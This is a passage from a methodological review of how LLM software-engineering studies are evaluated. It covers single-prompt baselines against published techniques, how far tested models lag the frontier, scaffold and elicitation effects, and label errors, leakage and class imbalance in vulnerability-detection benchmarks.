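The upper figure is hard to defend. In one of the mixed cases, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain, found 103 of 111 real vulnerabilities with no false alarms. The prompt found all 111 but also reported 176 that didn't exist, which makes it a poor replacement for someone who has to check every warning. Other mixed results are much closer. PatchDiff, the test-writing tool from the last section, did better than the prompt on one set of patches and worse on another.

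Two of the labels also don't fit the study's own definitions. The comparison with a tool that turns written requirements into formal ones counts as mixed, though the prompt tied with the tool on four datasets and lost on the other two. The comparison with a repair tool counts as a win for the prompt, though the prompt did worse on one of the eleven programming languages, Java, with 66% against the tool's 86%. With both labels corrected, the prompt has 12 wins, 9 mixed results and 14 losses, and the range becomes 34% to 60%.

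The lower figure uses the better result from two prompts. In two of the 13 wins, the plain prompt, which described only the task, did worse than the technique, and the win came from the prompt that included the paper's own method. One of those two wins was by 0.8 points. With the plain prompt alone, there are 10 clear wins, or 29%.

Both figures are also rough for other reasons. With a limit of $15 per paper, Salsabil and colleagues could test the full dataset for only 15 of the 35 papers. They tested between 10% and 70% of the dataset for 16 papers, and 5% to 7% for the other four. The published scores come from the full datasets, and Salsabil and colleagues ran no significance tests, so some narrow wins and losses may be due to chance, which could raise or lower the count.

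Contamination probably favours the prompt. The prompt beat every technique on HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, and three of the 13 wins depend partly on that benchmark. Salsabil and colleagues point out that the older models had probably seen HumanEval too. But a newer model has had more chances to see any public dataset, and nothing in the earlier experiments on memorisation suggests that the effect is equal across models.

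The selection of papers also favours the prompt, because it excludes 19 techniques with very large inputs, such as one that translates whole repositories from C to Rust. A single prompt is least likely to replace these techniques. If they had been included and the prompt had lost to all of them, the 37% would fall to about 26%.

On the other hand, the baseline was deliberately minimal, and Sonnet 4.6 was no longer among the strongest models by the end of the study. Salsabil and colleagues expect that a simple loop with access to tools would close much of the remaining gap. They didn't test this, but it is plausible for techniques whose advantage comes from running code and reading the errors.

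For perhaps a third of the testable techniques, someone with access to a current model would do better to write a prompt than to install the published tool. This reflects badly on papers less than a year old, but it doesn't show that the techniques contribute nothing.

### Separating the technique from the model

The study changed two things at once: it removed the technique and it upgraded the model. To separate their effects, researchers need four measurements.

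| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | A | C |
| With the technique | B | D |

Salsabil and colleagues measured C and took B from the papers. The difference between them is

C − B = (C − A) − (B − A)

which is the gain from the newer model minus the gain that the technique gave the older one. What the technique is worth today is D − C, and the study didn't measure D. Suppose that B is 60% and C is 70%. If D is 70%, the technique has become pointless. If D is 85%, it is worth 15 points and people should use it with the new model. If D is 62%, it does harm. A prompt that "wins" by ten points is compatible with all three.

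The prompt that described the technique's steps doesn't fill the gap, because the model couldn't carry out many of them. When a technique used a code analyser, for example, the model had none to run. This prompt did better than the plain one for 12 papers and worse for 14.

The cases where a newer model with a plain prompt did worse than an older model with the technique are more informative. With a plain prompt, the older model would probably have done no better than the newer one, so the technique probably improved the older model's results. These cases are therefore fairly good evidence that the techniques do something that a generation or more of model progress has not replaced.

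### What happened to AutoVerus

Salsabil and colleagues open their argument with AutoVerus, a 2025 system that writes proofs for Rust programs. The tool Verus checks whether such a proof shows that the code meets its specification. In their account, AutoVerus solved 20% of a new benchmark, and two months after its publication Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% with a single straightforward prompt.

Both numbers come from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes several of AutoVerus's creators. But AutoVerus scored 20% running on o4-mini, a small and older model. Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% with one prompt inside a general coding agent, where it could run Verus any number of times, read the error messages, revise the proof and search the standard library. The 35 comparisons, by contrast, used a single call to a model. Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task,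 and only 21 of its 688 successes needed just one run.

With o4-mini, a general coding agent solved 17% of the tasks, slightly fewer than AutoVerus, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the jump from 20% to 81% seems to come from the newer model. The example supports the claim that model progress overtook AutoVerus, but it provides very little evidence about what a single prompt can do.

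Yang and colleagues also built a much larger successor to AutoVerus, with over 16 specialised agents for different kinds of proof step and another agent that chooses between them. They ran it and a general coding agent on five models, using a benchmark of 849 tasks. This comes close to the four-way comparison above.

| Model | General coding agent | Custom proof system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
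| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5 (open) | 25% | 45% | +20 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | −14 |

The same technique adds 24 points to the score of the weakest model, o4-mini, and takes 14 from that of the strongest, Sonnet 4.5. A paper that tested only one of them would report a large gain or a loss, depending on which it chose.

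The custom system has agents that repair syntax, which o4-mini seems to have needed much more than Sonnet 4.5. With the general agent, o4-mini's final proofs had syntax errors in 38% of tasks, compared with 0.9% for Sonnet 4.5. The custom system also makes a model fix one error at a time, which may have slowed Sonnet 4.5. On one task, it took ten such steps to find the proof and passed the 20-minute limit. Without that restriction, it wrote a 53-line change and finished on the third try, in two and a half minutes.

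The budgets were not equal, though. Only the custom system had a fixed limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes. With Sonnet 4.5, it cost $1.50 per task against $5.60 for the general agent, so part of its 14-point loss may come from doing less work. With o4-mini, it ran for an average of 12.8 minutes per task, while the general agent stopped after 3.3, so part of its 24-point gain may come from running longer. The team ran each combination only once, but repeated runs on a sample of tasks differed by only a point or two, so noise is unlikely to explain the pattern.

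### The case for techniques that help weaker models

Researchers whose technique loses to a newer model can reply that not everyone can use that model. A bank or a hospital may not be allowed to send its code to an outside company, and a tool that runs on every code change has to be cheap. The custom system adds 20 points to Qwen3.5, which anyone can download and run, so it is useful in these cases. With GPT-5, the custom system solves 56% of tasks at $0.52 per task, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 in a general agent solves 94% at $13.65 per task.

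The single-prompt study contains an even stronger example. The security reviewer in the table above runs on CodeLlama-7B, a small model fine-tuned for the task, and it scored twice as high as a prompted Sonnet 4.6. Some of that lead may come from learning how this dataset describes and labels problems, which a prompt with an example or two can't convey. Even so, a small model with special training can clearly beat a much larger one at a narrow task.

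This defence works only if the paper claims no more than the defence supports. The claim "our technique improves models that run on local hardware" needs a different baseline from "our technique is the state of the art in proof generation". For the first claim, the technique should be compared with other things a user of a small model could do, such as trying again. On 100 of the proof tasks, o4-mini in the custom system solved 41% in one run and 56% in at least one of three. Verus checks whether each proof is correct, so the user can keep the ones that pass. A fair test of the custom system on o4-mini would also give the general agent repeated attempts, until it had used as much time or money as the custom system.

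The defence is also weaker when the user can pay a little more. With the custom system, o4-mini solved 41% of the tasks at about $0.70 each. With a general agent, GPT-5 solved 50% at $1.30 each, without the 15,600 lines of code that the custom system adds to AutoVerus.

### Missing baselines, and baselines without a language model

Some studies have no baseline, meaning they don't compare their method with any other. *Software Architecture Meets LLMs* (Schmid, Hey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on language models for software architecture, the high-level design of a program. Of the 14 studies whose evaluations it analysed, five had no baseline. The language model consistently did better than the baseline in six of the other nine, had mixed results in two and did worse in one. The review concludes that language models "often outperform baselines". That is true of the nine studies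 with a baseline, but the other five don't show whether an older method would have done just as well.

A good baseline need not involve a language model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) tested 12 language models on a task that software engineering researchers do themselves, deciding which papers belong in a literature review. They also trained four traditional classifiers on 50 labelled papers from each of two reviews. In the first review, the best language models were right about 82% of the time and most of the classifiers about 74%. In the second, the best language model scored 83%, while logistic regression, a statistical method that runs in moments on a laptop, scored 80%.

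The margins of error overlapped, and Hida and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent evidence that the language models are better. The first comparison had only 76 papers left for testing and could easily have missed a real gap of several points, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal. The language models needed no labelled papers, but anyone who has already labelled 50 may gain little by paying for a language model.

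The study also shows the value of a trivial baseline. A program that rejects every paper would be right 61.1% of the time in the first review, because most of the candidate papers don't belong in it. Two of the language models scored exactly 61.1%, which could look like a modest success without that comparison.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, turn this into a measure of how much a complicated method adds:

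strength of the simple baseline = (S − T) / (M − T)

where S is the simple baseline's score, T is the trivial one's and M is the score of the method under test. A value of 1 means that the simple baseline does just as well. For the literature reviews, the traditional classifiers come to roughly 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

They mainly propose having an AI agent build the missing baselines. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had introduced new deep learning methods. For each task, Claude Opus 5 had to write a reasonable baseline that ran in 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, without any pretrained model. The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. The agent could often see the score it had to match, which may have helped it a little. Some of its programs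 trained small neural networks, so not all the baselines were simple.

Nobody has tried quite the same thing in software engineering, but the single-prompt study is similar. Running one automatically written prompt cost about $7 per paper. Most of the work went into rebuilding each paper's evaluation, which took several hours. Researchers who propose a new technique have already built that evaluation, so adding a baseline of this kind would take them very little extra time or money.

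## Do studies test the models that their conclusions are about?

The comparisons in the last section can be fair even when both methods run on an old model. But many studies propose no technique and only test whether language models can do a task. They then draw a conclusion about "LLMs" from a few models run in one particular way.

Suppose a team gives GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, 500 functions and asks in a single prompt whether each one has a security flaw. The model does little better than guessing. The paper names GPT-4o mini in the methods section, calls it "the LLM" in the discussion, and concludes in the abstract that "LLMs cannot reliably detect vulnerabilities". It comes out in 2026, and later papers cite the abstract. Every number in the paper may be right, but the team didn't test a stronger model or let GPT-4o mini run any code, so the experiment can't show what language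 models in general can do.

The proof-writing experiment from the last section shows how much the choice of model can matter. The general coding agent solved most of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that had tested the same agent only with o4-mini, released about five months earlier, might reasonably have concluded that language models can't yet verify real software.

When studies draw conclusions about models they didn't test, they mostly make those models look worse than they are. If an old model can do a task, a newer one usually can too, so an old model's success is much better evidence about newer models than its failure is.

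### Age, product tier and elicitation

The model a study tests may be weaker than the one its readers have in mind. Even a team that starts with the best model available will publish months later, and by then model developers have usually released better ones. Most developers also sell models of several sizes at once, and a team that has to run thousands of prompts may choose GPT-4o mini over GPT-4o to save money.

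The last reason is elicitation, meaning the prompts, settings, tools and effort that researchers use to bring out what a model can do. Even the best model can perform poorly if researchers turn off its reasoning mode or give it no way to run code.

These problems have different remedies. Testing a higher-tier model costs money, and better elicitation takes engineering work. Faster publication makes the results less dated but can't make them fully current.

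### How far behind are the models in published studies?

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the age and tier of the models tested across the research literature. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of publications, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task. These papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and a large group comes from other fields.

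To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from many benchmarks, using a statistical model that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available when its experiments ran, minus the score of the best model it tested.

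The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, so the models in papers improved only about two thirds as fast as the best ones. 17% of the papers had no gap because they tested the best model available at the time.

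These figures depend heavily on two guesses. Most papers don't give the dates of their experiments, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Many papers also name the model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. The main analysis treats "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, even in a paper from 2026.

| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap (points) |
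|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Undated experiments ran on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated experiments ran 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a date | 3.52 |
| Papers whose main model is an unspecified "ChatGPT" left out | 7.58 |
| Unspecified "ChatGPT" means GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025 | 3.49 |
| Weakest model in each paper counts, not the strongest | 14.01 |

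The estimate of 3.52 requires no guess about dates, but it isn't necessarily the best one for the whole literature, because researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully, and medical papers are far more likely than coding papers to give a date. The data support a gap of between 3 and 15 points, or roughly 3 to 14 months of progress. No paper can test a model better than the best one available, so a gap above zero is expected. The gap's growth is more informative. It stayed positive under every assumption about dates, though it fell as low as 1.83 points a year.

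When two people independently identified the main model in a sample of papers, their agreement fell below the standard that the team had set in advance. The plan required the team to pause and fix the procedure, but the team missed this step. Other rules for choosing the main model gave median gaps of 10.45 to 14.01 points, so this flaw probably affected the result less than the guesses about dates and "ChatGPT" did.

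### The figures for coding papers

Gringras and Salahshoor don't give a separate median for coding in their text. The medians for the five named fields ranged from 3.09 points for scientific reasoning to 12.63 for education, so the median for coding must lie between those two. The gap grew in all five fields.

The coding figure would be especially uncertain, because only about one coding paper in 20 states when its experiments ran. For the rest, the researchers guessed the date by assuming a delay between experiments and publication. They generally assumed 180 days, but in one check they used a typical delay for each field, which was 155 days for coding. That is too long for a team that posted its results online a month after its experiments. Such a team could have used a newer model than the calculation assumes, so the calculation understates its gap. For a paper that spent a year in review,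 the calculation overstates the gap.

The index measures general ability, so it may also rank models that specialise in code too low. This can't have affected the overall result much, since such a model was the main one in only 11 of the 12,668 papers.

### What the audit says about tier and elicitation

In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model although its developer already offered a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. This median covers only papers where a stronger model was available, so it can't be below zero, and it mostly reflects a few common pairs such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. On another index, from Artificial Analysis, the median difference was zero. The audit is therefore good evidence that many researchers use lower-tier models, but weak evidence about how much ability they give up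 by doing so.

The audit doesn't measure how many points studies lose through poor elicitation. It checks whether a paper reports settings such as reasoning mode and tools. Most papers don't, but a team may have used good settings without mentioning them. The 10.45-point gap doesn't include this loss either, because the index takes each model's best score across settings on each benchmark. A study that used a bare prompt would be further behind than its gap suggests.

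Gringras and Salahshoor also reran none of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. In a planned test, they did not find that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models. Those papers had gaps 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive conclusions, a difference well within the margin of error. This doesn't show that stronger models would have failed too, since teams with strong models may choose harder tasks. But it does mean that a negative result alone is no reason to assume the model was out of date.

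### From one model to "LLMs"

The same audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general. A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected the total using the model's error rate on 231 hand-labelled papers. In a hand-labelled sample, the share of papers making such general claims rose from 42% in 2022–2024 to 60% in 2025–2026.

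Not all of these abstracts overgeneralise. The rules count phrases such as "LLMs like ChatGPT-4" as claims about the whole class, and they treat a paper that tested ten leading models the same as a paper that tested one weak model. The 52.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of abstracts with an unsupported general claim, and the true share could be much lower. The audit also didn't follow any claim into later papers or news reports, so it doesn't show how often readers are misled.

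### How much can one model's score change?

The best evidence on elicitation comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change something else. CAIS ran three versions of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro in two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. All the runs used the highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
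|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smallest model in Codex did slightly better than the largest one in Terminus-2. A study that used only Terminus-2 would conclude that the small models are far behind, but in Codex they come within about four points of the full model. For the older GPT-5, CAIS found a difference of about 25 points between the scaffolds.

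CAIS chose the Terminus-2 scaffold to treat all models alike, but a uniform scaffold can still favour some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, so the scaffold's plain command line seems to have lowered the scores of the GPT models but not Claude's. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.0 if GPT-5.4 runs in Codex.

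An unsuitable scaffold can make a model look incapable of a task. *SWE-Test* (2026) asks models to find an input that makes a program reach a particular branch, which is useful for discovering vulnerabilities. Qwen3.7-Max solved none of the tasks in the Terminus 2 scaffold, but 13.3% in Qwen Coder, its own developer's scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 went from 3.7% to 16.7% in the same comparison, even though it used its tools more often in Terminus 2. Two models are too few to show how common such large effects are, but a study that used only Terminus 2 could easily have concluded that LLMs cannot do this task.

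Public leaderboards cover many more systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) grouped submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores range from 33.6% to 63.4%. For models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. When the same scaffold and model appeared more than once, the median range was 5.4 points, so chance and small updates probably don't explain most of the difference between scaffolds. But the comparison isn't controlled. A model with nine entries tends to have a wider range than one with two, and the teams may have allowed different budgets or numbers of attempts.

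### Budgets, effort and wording

More elaborate elicitation doesn't always raise a score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to work as a coding agent. When writing single methods for Django, the model scored 66.57 with no scaffold, 39.62 in a scaffold that allowed ten steps, and 63.51 when the limit was raised to 75. It had evidently been running out of steps, and a researcher who saw only the 39.62 could have mistaken this for a lack of skill. A 7-billion-parameter version of the same model scored higher in the ten-step scaffold (24.51) than with no scaffold (5.85).

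Reasoning effort is a setting on most recent models that controls how much text they produce before they answer. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build an entire codebase from scratch, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at several levels. Both solved more tasks and produced more text at each step up from "low" to "xhigh". Two papers on the same model can therefore report different results only because one used a higher setting.

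The wording of a prompt can greatly change the cost of running a coding agent. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 18 versions of the instructions for 24 coding tasks. Half of the versions kept the goal and acceptance criteria word for word. The study fixed its hypotheses in advance and collected 4,644 valid runs. The wording changed the cost by a factor of 2.4 to 7.4, and the choice of scaffold changed it by a factor of 5 to 30. If a study caps spending or steps, a prompt that makes the agent do unnecessary work may also lower its score.

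### Are newer models less sensitive?

Some recent results suggest that scaffolds now matter less. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, and the gaps between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. Token use varied more. One of the models, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold with only a command line, and half as many in one that also had tools for reading, searching and editing files.

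Technical accidents can also look like failures of the model. In 13 of these runs, the agent rebuilt part of a project with a version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) that differed from the grader's, and the grader crashed.

But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled experiment outside coding, found no sign that stronger models are generally less sensitive to the scaffold. It tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The largest effect, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, although the researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. It would be unwise to assume that a good model makes up for a careless set-up.

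Gringras and Salahshoor multiply these losses together in an illustration that takes Claude Opus 4.6 from 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified down to about 10% in nine steps, such as turning off reasoning and removing the scaffold. The calculation is not good evidence about elicitation. Only three of the steps use direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The step labelled "reasoning", for example, compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4. The other six steps are estimates. Multiplying the losses also assumes that they are independent, and the Django example, where the same scaffold helped one model and hurt the other, is a reason to doubt that.

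### When an old model or a plain set-up is the right choice

A study of an old or cheap model can be what its readers need. If a hospital has approved only one model for its programmers, a test of that model is more useful to them than a test of a better one they can't use. A team that wants others to repeat its experiment in five years may prefer a model that anyone can download and keep. Low cost can also be a good reason to choose a model, as the last section noted.

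Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis using the best *affordable* model at each date as the comparison, but they lacked the historical prices. Their gap therefore does not distinguish a sensible choice of a cheap model from a careless choice.

Efforts to get the best performance from a model can also overstate what ordinary users get. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 tasks, while 184 were solved by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a more extreme case from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 solved every task when given the best scaffold for each one.

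These totals are good evidence that a failure in one scaffold doesn't always reflect a limit of the model. But a user doesn't know in advance which scaffold will succeed. Five agents also get five tries, so some of the extra successes would probably have come from running the same agent again.

Benchmark tasks can also be unrealistically detailed. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites evidence that overly detailed issue descriptions raise success rates. Real users often write a vague sentence or two, and they may never change the default effort setting.

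However, a bare prompt or a neutral scaffold doesn't represent ordinary use either. A paid coding assistant usually comes with the developer's own scaffold, such as Codex. In the CAIS and *SWE-Test* comparisons, the GPT, Qwen and Kimi models did better with their developers' scaffolds, so the plain scaffold understated what a typical customer would get.

The right set-up therefore depends on the claim. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that researchers who want to measure a model test it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change. If they want to measure a product, they can treat the model and its scaffold as one system. The paper found that model rankings were similar across scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, with a reliability of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a web-browsing benchmark, reliability was only 0.15, though that estimate is very uncertain,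 with a range from almost 0 to 0.58. Still, one scaffold may be enough on some benchmarks and badly misleading on others, and researchers can't tell which without trying a second.

A claim that language models *cannot* do something needs the most demanding test, with the strongest models available, suitable tools and enough time. If that is too expensive for the full dataset, a team can run the test on a sample. The team can also test models from several generations, as in the proof-writing experiment, to see whether the limitation is shrinking. A team that can do neither can still publish a useful result about GPT-4o mini with one prompt and no tools, as long as the abstract specifies that model and setup.

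## Do the datasets resemble the software they are meant to stand for?

A study can test a strong model with good tools and still mislead if its tasks are unlike the work its conclusion is about. Statisticians call that work the target population. For the claim "models can fix bugs in business software", the target population might be all the bugs that companies' programmers deal with in a year, and the benchmark is a sample of them. The sample is representative if it resembles the population in the ways that affect the result, such as the programming language, the type of project, the size of the task, how common defects are, and what information a developer would have.

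Researchers rarely choose a dataset's tasks at random. They use public tasks that they can run and grade automatically, which favours popular open-source projects with good tests.

### A few projects and a few kinds of task

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 repositories, all in Python. Django alone supplies 231 tasks (46%) and SymPy another 75 (15%). Suppose a model solves 80% of the Django tasks and 60% of the tasks in every other project. It would score 69% on the benchmark, but 62% if each project counted equally. Neither score is strong evidence of how well the model would work on a different kind of software in another language, such as a payroll system in Java.

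This concentration probably inflates models' scores. The experiment with disguised code showed that models have learned Django unusually well, and about a third of the benchmark's tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

Research as a whole is also concentrated on certain tasks. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) classified 4,790 papers from three leading software engineering conferences, including 1,939 that use or study AI. Between 2018–2022 and 2023–2026, code generation grew from 3.9% to 12.9% of the AI papers, and test generation, program repair and vulnerability detection each gained between 2.7 and 4.6 percentage points. Testing and other checks on software gained 53 AI papers a year. Requirements and design, the work of deciding what to build and how to organise it, gained only about five, and lost about eight papers a year that don't involve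 AI.

A language model assigned the topics from titles and abstracts and agreed with human annotators on 67% to 82% of a sample, so small differences between topics aren't reliable. The large differences are probably real, and they mean that a conclusion about "software engineering" is often based on the parts of the job that are easiest to grade automatically.

A shortage of benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since the 291 that Hu and colleagues reviewed include some for requirements. To improve benchmark quality, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) proposes HOW2BENCH, a checklist of 55 criteria for building code benchmarks. Based on a survey of researchers, it attributes flawed benchmarks partly to the effort that careful work takes and partly to a lack of awareness of its importance. The flaws can be serious, as they are in benchmarks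 for vulnerability detection.

### Functions with the wrong label

Most studies of vulnerability detection show a model one function at a time and ask whether the function has a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% set up the task this way. About two thirds of the papers used at least one of the datasets BigVul, Devign and ReVeal.

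Researchers usually build such a dataset by finding commits (saved sets of changes) that fixed a vulnerability and labeling the earlier version of every function those commits changed as vulnerable. But a fix often changes functions that were not vulnerable. One fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, although only one had the flaw. The developers had just added debugging messages to the other three.

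*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked such labels by running the code. An agent running Claude Opus 5 took each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets and rebuilt the code as it stood before and after the fix. It then tried to write an input that triggered the flaw, and ran that input on both versions. A label counted as confirmed only if the agent could trace the failure to the labelled function. To reject a label, the agent needed evidence that the suspect code had run without causing the fault, because it might have failed to trigger the flaw only by trying the wrong inputs.

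The table compares the results with two earlier sets of manual checks, which covered 50 to 100 functions per dataset. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported one set and introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labelling rules. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable if the fix changed only that function, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it.

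| Dataset | Correct by hand, Ding and colleagues | Correct by hand, Risse and colleagues | Confirmed by running, Zhang and Chen | Rejected by running | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% | 11% | 34% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | not tested | 92% | 1% | 6% |

All three checks find a larger share of correct labels in DiverseVul than in BigVul, but they disagree on the exact shares, and the two manual checks disagree on whether BigVul or Devign is more accurate. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Zhang and Chen count any security-relevant defect in the function, even one the fix didn't address, so their agent confirmed as vulnerable 17 BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues had judged secure. When two of the paper's authors reviewed a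 sample without seeing the agent's verdicts, they agreed with at least 90% of its decisions in every group.

These labelling errors follow a pattern, so they can raise a detector's score, whereas random errors would normally lower it. A detector that trains on one part of BigVul can learn which functions tend to change in security fixes, then score well on the test by repeating the mistake. CodeT5, a small language model trained for this task, had an F1 of 0.88 on BigVul with the original labels and 0.61 when the same predictions were scored against corrected labels. It still found 83% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 94% to 48%. F1 fell for all five detectors on both BigVul and DiverseVul. The correction also removed undecided functions from the tests, so wrong labels may not account for the whole drop. But when Zhang and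 Chen left out the relabelled functions as well, CodeT5 had an F1 of 0.82, which suggests that wrong labels account for most of the drop.

### Copies and random splits

These detectors learn from one part of a dataset (the training set) and are tested on another. If the same function is in both, the detector can recall the answer. Ding and colleagues searched the training sets of four datasets for exact copies of the vulnerable test functions, ignoring differences in spacing. They found copies of 18.9% of those functions in CVEFixes, 12.7% in BigVul and 3.3% in DiverseVul. DiverseVul's makers had removed duplicates but missed copies with different spacing.

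Copies can also lower a score if their labels conflict. Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in their three datasets were also labelled "not vulnerable" somewhere in those datasets. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so they matter mainly to researchers who combine datasets.

Many studies split their data at random, which causes a less obvious leak. A developer who finds a mistake in one function often fixes the same mistake in several others at once, and a random split can put some of these functions in the training set and the rest in the test set. It can also put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, faulty version in the test set. In real use, a detector is trained on past data and has to find vulnerabilities that appear later.

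Keeping related functions together doesn't always lower every performance measure. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) retrained the detector LineVul with all the functions from each vulnerability on the same side of the training-test split. Its precision dropped significantly, but it mostly found more of the vulnerable functions, possibly because the new split also put more of them in its training set.

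PrimeVul removes duplicate functions and keeps functions from the same commit in the same split. It splits the data by date, using the oldest 80% of functions for training and the newest 10% for testing. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul, it had an F1 of 68%. Its F1 on PrimeVul was 3% after training on BigVul and 18% after training on PrimeVul.

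StarCoder2's fall in F1 from 68% on BigVul to 18% on PrimeVul is good evidence that the BigVul score was misleading. The drop doesn't measure the effect of any single flaw, because PrimeVul changed the labels, the handling of duplicates, the split and the share of vulnerable functions all at once. A lower share of vulnerable functions reduces F1 even for an equally good detector. If StarCoder2 had kept its BigVul rates of hits and false alarms, this change alone would have lowered its F1 to roughly 57%, so the other changes must explain most of the drop.

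### What happens when vulnerabilities are rare

Nearly half the functions in Devign carry the label "vulnerable". In real code the share is far smaller. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives one in 500 C functions as an example. The difference hardly matters for sensitivity, the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags, or for specificity, the share of safe functions that it clears. It matters enormously for precision:

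precision = (sensitivity × v) / (sensitivity × v + (1 − specificity) × (1 − v))

where v is the share of functions that are vulnerable. The table applies this to 10,000 functions and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Share vulnerable | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 18 | 998 | 1.8% |

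On the balanced set, nine in ten of the detector's alarms are real. When 1% of functions are vulnerable, a developer using the same detector has to check about twelve alarms to find one real flaw. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of safe functions instead of 10%.

Current models can fall well short of that. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, found that general frontier models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of safe samples. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, even a model that caught every flaw and wrongly flagged only 15% of safe functions would have a precision of about 6%.

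That calculation assumes that the safe functions in the test are as hard to judge as ordinary ones. They are often much harder, because researchers tend to use the repaired version of a vulnerable function, which may differ from the original by a single line. Most functions in a real project look nothing like a known vulnerability. A balanced test can therefore overstate precision by making flaws too common, and overstate the false-alarm rate by making the safe functions too difficult. Researchers who want to know how a detector would perform on a real project have to run it on one, or at least on a sample with realistic proportions of flaws and ordinary code.

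Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also a poor guide. StarCoder2 classified 97.1% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set correctly, but a program that called every function safe would have scored about 97.3%. Ding and colleagues propose setting the detector's threshold so that it flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, and counting how many vulnerabilities it misses. At that threshold, StarCoder2 missed 90% of the vulnerable functions, even after training on PrimeVul.

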